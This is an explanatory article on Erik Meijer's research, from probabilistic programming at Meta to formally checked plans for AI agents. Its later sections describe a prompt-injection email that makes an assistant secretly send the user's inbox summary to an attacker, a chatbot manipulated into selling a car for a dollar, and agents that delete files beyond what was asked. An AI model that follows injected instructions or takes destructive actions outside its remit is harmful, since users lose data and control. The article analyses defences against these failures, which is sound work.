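### Newtonian Monte Carlo

Metropolis-Hastings is inefficient if its proposals are poor, because small steps explore slowly and the method rejects most large ones. *Newtonian Monte Carlo* (Arora, Tehrani and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem eight months before the Bean Machine paper, which has the same ten authors. The method calculates the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the posterior at the current point. It then finds a standard distribution whose logarithm has the same slope and curvature there, and draws its proposal from that distribution.

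The coin shows how this works. Let *h* be the probability of heads and *t* the probability of tails. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is 7 log *h* + 3 log *t*, with second derivatives −7/*h*² and −3/*t*². For probabilities that add up to one, the rule gives two parameters:

```
heads:  1 − h² × (−7/h²) = 8
tails:  1 − t² × (−3/t²) = 4
```

(The full rule also has a term for mixed derivatives, which is zero here.) The result is the Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, exactly the posterior. Since *h* and *t* cancel out, the first proposal comes from the posterior wherever the method starts. In most models the proposal distribution only approximates the posterior, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for the difference.

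Using second derivatives usually takes too much computation for large models. A model with 100 variables of 10 numbers each has 1,000 unknowns, and updating them all together means inverting a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which takes roughly 1,000³, or a billion, operations. Updating one variable at a time takes 100 small inversions of about 10³ operations each, or 100,000 in all.

Arora and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with each system they compared. On a logistic regression with 20,000 data points, their method took 18 seconds and Stan took 41. On a regression designed to handle outliers, their method was slower than Stan at 20,000 data points (68 seconds versus 39) but about twice as fast at a million. On an annotation model with 10,000 items, their method took 61 seconds, Stan took 387, and JAGS, an older system well suited to that model, took 31.

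By contrast, Bean Machine took 8,560 seconds on a similar model with a tenth as many items, even though it used Newtonian Monte Carlo for the continuous variables. The settings were not identical, but most of the gap probably came from Bean Machine's general-purpose Python code, and Newtonian Monte Carlo itself seems to have been a good method.

### Gradient descent that tunes itself

The group also worked on differentiable programming, in which software calculates how a program's result would change if its inputs changed slightly. Neural networks depend on this because training one means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. Gradient descent calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Someone has to choose the size of the step. Training is slow if the step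 is too small and may never settle if it is too large.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, use gradient descent to choose the step size as well. With weights *w*, step size α and a small constant κ, each update has two parts:

```
new α = α + κ × (current gradient · previous gradient)
new w = w − new α × current gradient
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If two successive gradients point the same way, the last step could have been longer, so α grows. If they point in opposite directions, the last step went too far, so α shrinks.

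The loss *w*² for a single weight *w* has gradient 2*w*. If *w* starts at 5, with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the first gradient is 10 and *w* moves to 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. The gradient is then 8, so α becomes 0.1 + 0.001 × 8 × 10 = 0.18, and the second step moves *w* to 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 2.56. With a fixed step size, *w* would have reached only 3.2.

Luís Almeida and others had already published this rule in 1999, and Atılım Güneş Baydin and others later rediscovered it and worked out the formula by hand. Doing this by hand is tedious for more complicated optimizers, because each has its own formula and several settings. Chandra and colleagues had the software derive the formula instead. To find the gradients, a library such as PyTorch records the calculation as a graph and works backwards through it. An ordinary optimizer cuts the graph after each step to keep it from growing. Chandra and colleagues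 moved the cut slightly further back, so that the step size stays in the graph and gets a gradient too.

Someone still has to choose κ, but another optimizer can tune κ, and another can tune that one. Baydin and others had predicted that such towers would be less sensitive to the settings at the top. The 2019 experiments supported this only when the initial step sizes were too small. All the towers did badly when the initial step size was above 100. Each level added a little computation.

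Chandra, Xie and colleagues published the final version, also titled *Gradient Descent*, in 2022. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 misclassified 8.99% of the test images. Adding a second optimizer to adjust the step size reduced the error to 4.81%. The improvement was partly due to 0.01 being a poor choice. A fixed step size of about 0.45, which one of the towers had found, reduced the error to 2.80%. So the method mainly protects people from bad settings. With a language model trained on Tolstoy, it recovered most of the performance lost to a step size that was too small, but it did no better than a step size chosen by an expert.

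The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) lists it among 13 winners in the main track and calls its potential impact "tremendous", because gradient descent is everywhere. Kartik Chandra, the first author of both versions, was at Stanford in 2019 and a doctoral student at MIT by 2022. Meijer and nine other Facebook employees co-wrote the first version with him, but Meijer was the only one of them on the second.

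### Predictive test selection

Meijer's biography also mentions a tool that chooses which tests to run when a programmer changes some code. Mateusz Machalica and other Facebook engineers developed it in 2018. Meijer cites it as an example of his team's work, but he did not write the paper about it.

Facebook Engineering's *Predictive test selection* explains that the company's engineers all work on one main version of the code, so each change needs thorough testing before it is merged. Running every relevant test on every change uses a lot of resources, and most of the tests pass. The tool learns from a large record of past changes and test results to predict which tests are likely to fail. According to *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025), the tool's inputs include each test's history, how often the files in the change are modified, how many people have worked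 on them, and the number of links between those files and the test in the code's dependency graph. The tool also accounts for "flaky" tests, which can pass and fail on the same code.

In use at Facebook, the tool halved the infrastructure cost of testing while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests. If a change breaks three tests and the tool runs only two of them, the tool misses one failure but still catches the change.

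Others have continued this work. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) builds on the same method but leaves out data about individual developers, partly because of privacy regulations and works council rules. It also points out that a test's failure history cannot predict its first failure.

### The end of the Probability team

In November 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, laid off 11,000 people, including the whole Probability team. VentureBeat quotes Thomas Ahle, a researcher on the team, who counted 50 members besides managers. Nineteen worked on Bayesian modelling, 17 on AI for chip design and compilers, nine on ranking and recommendations, and five on making machine learning more efficient. The NeurIPS award came less than two weeks after the layoffs.

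Lippert was one of those who lost their jobs. In *a long expected update*, written on his last day, Lippert (2022) says the probabilistic programming team was regularly deploying models that saved millions of dollars a year more than they cost. One model estimated which of two content reviewers was more likely to be right when they disagreed about a post, which is close to the annotation problem in the Bean Machine paper. It spared Meta the cost of a third reviewer and meant fewer people had to look at toxic posts. Another model predicted whether an experiment had enough participants to give a reliable result.

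The savings figures are his own, and he was understandably angry. But his explanation for the closure is convincing: "A team that reduces costs of other teams is not on anyone's critical path." Other departments could carry on without its help, at a higher cost that nobody would trace back to the layoffs.

He expected Meta to abandon his last three years of work permanently, and development of Bean Machine does seem to have largely stopped. The Bean Machine website still calls it a beta and warns of very little capacity for new features. Researchers still refer to it, for example in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026).

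Meijer stayed at Meta and moved to the organisation that ran PyTorch. He told Goldman (2024), in *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues with at least 3 more*, that ChatGPT appeared around the time of the layoffs and put much of what Probability had been attempting within reach. He decided that the problem of programmers' productivity was "essentially solved" and turned to office workers in general. He was free to do so because he had no team left to support, and he said he was "rather grateful" for the push.

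Meijer's account fits the tools for programmers better than Bean Machine. Lippert says his team worked on business decisions with clear measures of success, not on developer productivity. A chatbot that writes code does not work out which of two reviewers a company should believe. Bayesian modelling was also the largest part of Probability, so the account leaves out much of what the layoffs ended.

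He left Meta in March 2024. "There were no layoffs or anything thrilling involved," he wrote on LinkedIn, according to DatacenterDynamics. He was still optimistic about Meta, but he saw no advantage in working for a large company for building on large language models. Training such models costs billions, he told Goldman, but he only needed to call one over the internet. He turned down offers from several AI companies and started work on Automind, an AI assistant for businesses, and Universalis, a language for its users.

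## After Meta: programs written by AI and checked before they run

### Automind and Universalis

Office workers spend much of their time switching between applications that each solve one kind of problem. With Automind, Meijer wanted to give them a single assistant, personalised for each user, that could help with any task. He told Goldman that few start-ups offered the security, privacy and reliability that companies need. He compared products that promised to let you chat with your PDF in five minutes to the "get fit quick" ads on the backs of comic books.

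Companies employ many software engineers to make other employees more productive. In *From AI Software Engineers to AI Knowledge Workers*, Meijer (2024) suggested letting the other employees automate their own work without the engineers. But people who cannot program cannot easily review a program, so he wanted to build safety into Universalis itself.

By 2026 safety had become his main subject. He is now a research scholar at Leibniz Labs, and his speaker profile for the AI Engineer World's Fair describes Automind as an "agent harness" built around checked plans. An agent is an LLM-based system that acts by calling external tools, for example to send email, and the harness is the software that carries out those calls. Little else about Leibniz Labs is public. AI Engineer's directory page, *Leibniz Labs*, connects it only with Meijer's research. He told the conference audience that he was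 not announcing a product and hoped some of them would build one. The office assistant of 2024 does not seem to have reached the market.

### The LLM as a neural computer

The design began with an analogy. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations* (2024), treats an LLM as the core of a new kind of computer:

| Ordinary computer | "Neural computer" |
|---|---|
| Memory | The context, meaning the text the LLM receives with a question |
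| Loading data from disk when needed | Finding relevant documents and adding them to the context |
| Instructions | Tools, such as a weather service |
| Branch predictor, which guesses the next instruction | The LLM, which proposes the next tool call |
| Registers, which hold values | Named variables, which hold the tools' results |

A branch predictor guesses what comes next in an existing program, whereas the LLM makes up the program one instruction at a time.

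Meijer used variables to keep LLMs from altering the results of tool calls. If a weather service reports an implausible 10,000°F in Palo Alto, an LLM may replace it with 100°F in its answer to the user. In Meijer's design, the LLM writes `WEATHER("Palo Alto", @weather)`, and separate software calls the service, stores the result as `@weather` and inserts it into the answer. The LLM handles only the variable's name, except in rare cases where it needs the value and gets it through a special tool.

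The example is a little awkward, since 10,000°F is obviously wrong and there was good reason to doubt it. With variables, the user gets the absurd figure, which is still better than an invented but plausible one because the user can see that something is wrong.

In this design, each tool ran as soon as the LLM called it. If a call failed, the software backed up and asked for an alternative. This works for a weather query but not for an email, which nobody can unsend. Meijer already had in mind requiring the LLM to supply a proof that its code obeyed a security policy. He expected models to become good enough to write such proofs.

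### Universalis

A series of tool calls with explanations in between is a kind of program. With a name and parameters, it becomes a tool that other programs can call. Universalis is a language for writing such programs. Its name refers to Leibniz's plan for a universal science, in which people would write down all knowledge in one notation and reason about it by calculation.

Meijer, in *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (2025), gives the example of Alice, who buys apples for `@B` dollars and sells them for `@S`. A shortened version of the program is:

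```
Alice paid $[@B] and received $[@S].
Her profit was $[@D is (@S-@B)], or [@P is (@D/@B)*100]%.
```

The parts in square brackets are code and the rest is explanation. If Alice pays $10 and receives $17, the program computes a profit of $7, or 70%. Underneath, Universalis uses a restricted form of Prolog, a logic programming language. An LLM writes the programs, and Meijer wanted anyone who can write basic Excel formulas to be able to read them.

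Users can add conditions, which work like Excel's data-validation rules. For example, checking `@B > 0` before the program runs prevents a division by zero. Other conditions check the results afterwards. Programs can also branch, and an operation for one file automatically works on a list of files, so users don't need to write loops.

But readable explanations can mislead. If Alice sells the apples for $8, the formulas correctly give −2 and −20%, but the word "profit" stays in the text, both here and in Meijer's full version. Readers can also miss mistakes in the code. One of his examples, which converts a directory of files to PDF, calls the directory `@dir`, `@src` and `@directory` in turn. This is probably an editing slip, but a machine would catch it immediately.

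### Checking a plan before it runs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer applies it to AI agents, starting with the example of an attack on an email assistant.

The assistant has two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. A user asks for a summary of the inbox, where an email from an attacker contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address and not mention it. The LLM cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, so it follows the attacker's instructions as if the user had given them, and the user sees a normal summary. Hiding instructions in data so that an LLM follows them is called prompt injection.

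Meijer finds the usual defences too weak. Tests can show that an agent misbehaves but not that it never will. Users who have to approve every action soon click "Allow" without reading. Software that monitors the agent can interrupt it, but perhaps only after it has read private mail.

He proposes instead that the LLM write the whole plan before it receives any mail. In outline:

```
emails  = fetch_mail()
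summary = summarize(emails)
return summary
```

The actual plan is a data structure in JSON, a common text format, so other software can inspect it, as with the expression trees in HaskellDB and LINQ. When the attacker's email arrives, the plan is already fixed and has no step that sends anything. The email can still influence `summarize`, which calls an LLM of its own, but that call only produces text. The worst likely result is a misleading summary, which Meijer relies on conventional filters to prevent.

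The plan itself may also be harmful. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the LLM reads before it plans, and a malicious user can ask the LLM to leak data. So a separate checker compares the plan with a set of rules before anything runs. One rule forbids sending fetched mail, or anything derived from it, to an address outside the company.

Suppose the LLM adds the step `send_email(outsider, summary)`. The checker marks `emails` as private, and also `summary`, because the plan computes it from `emails`. When the checker finds `summary` in a message to an outsider, it rejects the plan before the assistant fetches any mail. Security engineers call this method taint analysis.

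Planning everything in advance is difficult when the right action depends on data that the LLM has not seen. Branches partly solve this, because the checker can examine both outcomes of a plan that pays an invoice only if it is under $500. But they don't help with a request like "do what my manager's latest email asks". The agent would have to read the email and then write a second plan, which the email's author could influence. The checker would still block anything in the second plan that the rules forbid, but not a harmful action that they allow.

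Meijer also acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's usefulness. He sees "strong indications" that models reason better this way, but he gives no figures.

### Deleting two files

The method can't catch a mistake that the specification allows, as another of Meijer's examples shows. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the obvious specification is that both files are gone afterwards. However, the deletion tool accepts patterns, so the LLM may produce the shorter plan `delete_file("*.txt")`, which meets the specification but also deletes every other text file.

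What is missing is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. If the directory also contains `notes.txt`, the two possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` gone? | All other files unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `*.txt` | Yes | No, `notes.txt` is gone too |
| Delete `foo.txt`, then `bar.txt` | Yes | Yes |

The checker runs before the plan does and has to allow for every possible directory. It therefore rejects the first plan even if the directory contains only those two files.

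Meijer's version of this fix is incomplete. He adds the frame condition to the deletion tool, which now guarantees that files not matching its pattern stay unchanged. The checker needs this guarantee to approve the second plan. But `notes.txt` matches `*.txt`, so the guarantee does not protect it, and the first plan still passes. To reject that plan, the checker also needs a frame condition in the user's request, which Meijer does not include. If an expert can overlook this in a two-file example, companies will make similar mistakes in their rules.

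Meijer adds run-time checks for properties that are hard or impossible to prove in advance. Java and .NET similarly check a program's types before it starts, but check each array index only when the program uses it.

Academics including Nada Amin of Harvard have since implemented the proposal. clauz3's *Guardians Synergies* describes what appears to be their system. It combines taint analysis, pre- and post-conditions, and rules about the order of tool calls. An ordering rule could require approval before any transfer of money. The operator still has to write the rules.

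### The one-dollar car

In his spring 2026 talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer discusses a customer who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a car for one dollar. In Meijer's design, the chatbot would have to write its decision as a program, and a checker would compare that program with the dealer's rules.

The rules describe the set of deals the dealer permits, and the program describes the set of deals the chatbot would make. The program is safe if every deal in the second set is also in the first.

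Suppose the lowest permitted price for one model is $30,000, and the chatbot's program accepts any offer of at least $1. The checker looks for a price *p* that the program accepts and the rules forbid:

```
p >= 1   and   p < 30,000
```

A price of $1 satisfies both conditions, so the checker rejects the program. If the LLM's next attempt accepts only offers of at least $32,000, the conditions become:

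```
p >= 32,000   and   p < 30,000
```

No number satisfies both, which proves that every deal the program would make is permitted.

Meijer uses an SMT solver for this, which is software that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. He describes the search as brute force, but a solver can rule out whole ranges at once, so it doesn't have to try every price above $32,000. The same kind of search works for other dangers. To prevent leaks, for example, the solver looks for a path from private data to the internet. To enforce permissions, it looks for a user who could perform a forbidden action.

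A program that refuses every customer would also pass the safety check, since it makes no forbidden deals. Meijer therefore also wants to check that the program does what the user asked. This requires a specification, which he would have software produce from the user's words. He jokes that "auto-formalizing" will sound better to a boss than "vibe coding", the popular name for letting an LLM write code without examining it closely.

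Mistakes in this translation are probably the most serious weakness of the proposal. If the software mistranslates the request, the checker may prove a plan correct even though it does the wrong thing. The dealer's rules can also be wrong. If someone enters the minimum price as $3,000 by mistake, the checker will approve a sale at $5,000. Meijer accepts that companies must formalise their business rules, because a plan can only be correct relative to a specification. His best protection against errors is to make the rules readable, which should work better for a price list than for a long set of exceptions.

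### Horn clauses, Lean and Python

Meijer writes both rules and plans as Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules. The rule about prices could look like this:

```
permitted(Model, Price)  if  minimum(Model, Min) and Price >= Min
```

He thinks anyone who understands SQL can understand this, because each clause describes a table. The table here lists models and permitted prices. A solver can also check such rules automatically.

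Lean, a popular language for writing mathematical proofs, can express far more, but it takes much more mathematical training. It automates some of the work, but people often have to guide its proofs step by step. Meijer also called it "butt ugly". His preference for something simpler makes sense for price lists and permissions.

Meijer objects to Python because importing a library can run arbitrary code. He said a library could even change the result of 2 + 3. Python makes that difficult for ordinary whole numbers, but a library can easily replace other functions. Some reasoning about Python programs is still possible. A related project, clauz3, runs them with symbols instead of actual values and proves properties of their calls to trusted functions.

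Meijer used Lean in his World's Fair talk of 30 June, *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust* (Meijer, 2026), but he does not insist on it. According to AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), he joked that Lean keeps investors' money flowing, and ended by saying that the principle matters and the language does not.

In this version the LLM supplies a proof along with its plan, and a checker verifies the proof before anything runs. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Nobody has to trust the LLM to find a correct proof, because the checker rejects false ones. Meijer credits the idea to academics who developed "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s.

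Meijer also said in the talk that proofs cannot show that a piece of text is safe, because nobody can define that mathematically, whereas it is easy to define a plan that deletes no files. In 2025 he had criticised AI companies for training models to follow human values, and argued that formal methods should enforce safety on top of unconstrained models. His later argument implies that formal methods cannot stop such a model from explaining how to make a bomb. He replied that words do no harm until a person acts on them, but this does not address the harm if someone does.

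### A measured comparison

The best evidence for this approach comes from a similar system by other researchers. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of that system on 207 tasks, including airline bookings, retail orders and work with files. An LLM writes a branching plan, and a verifier checks every branch against the rules. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a booking if it was made within the last 24 hours and refuses otherwise, because the plan never checks whether the passenger has already taken one of the flights. A monitor also checks each tool call just before it runs.

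With Soteria, none of the four LLMs tested broke any of the rules. With other safeguards, at most 93% of tasks were free of violations. Soteria's perfect score is to be expected, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used to count violations. The completion rates are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% when it had no safeguards. On the file and document tasks, it completed only 19% with Soteria and 12% with no safeguards.

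Verified plans alone did not prevent every violation. GPT-5.4-mini avoided violations on 74% of the airline tasks with unchecked plans, 80% with verified plans and 100% once the researchers added the monitor. Meijer's design might depend less on a monitor, since ordinary software carries out the plan. In Soteria, an LLM carries out the plan and can depart from it, and some plans run after only partial verification.

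An LLM drafted the rules for each of the three sets of tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand. This took a few hours per set and produced between 24 and 41 rules. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found that some rules were wrong and others were missing. The work is manageable, but a company should not expect to get its rules right the first time.

### Useful but not trusted

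Meijer expects people to stop writing code by hand. Gene Kim, who introduced the spring talk, said Meijer had called coding "a solved problem". In the talk, Meijer described code as free and disposable, so if a plan fails the check, the agent can throw it away and write another.

He would therefore treat agents as guilty until proven innocent. Courts presume people innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. With agents, he argues, allowing a harmful action is worse than refusing a harmless one.

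On the airline tasks, Soteria cost about $0.80 per task with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 without safeguards, because it wrote a new plan each time the customer replied. On the file and document tasks, it cost less than half as much as the unprotected agent, partly because the plan avoided wasted steps. Refusals can also harm customers, for example one who is entitled to a refund.

Meijer calls himself an "AI optimist" and uses agents for his own programming. The coding agent Claude Code deleted one of his files while he was preparing his June talk. He believes that agents will destroy anything that stands between them and their goal, including people. A deleted file is weak evidence for this belief, but his proposal does not depend on the belief being true, because the checker rejects a forbidden plan whether the LLM is hostile, mistaken or misled by an attacker.

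Meijer designed Universalis so that people could read the plans, but by June 2026 he thought that designers should stop making languages for humans, since machines now write, check and run the programs. That may be right for the plans, but someone still has to read the rules to see whether they express what people want.
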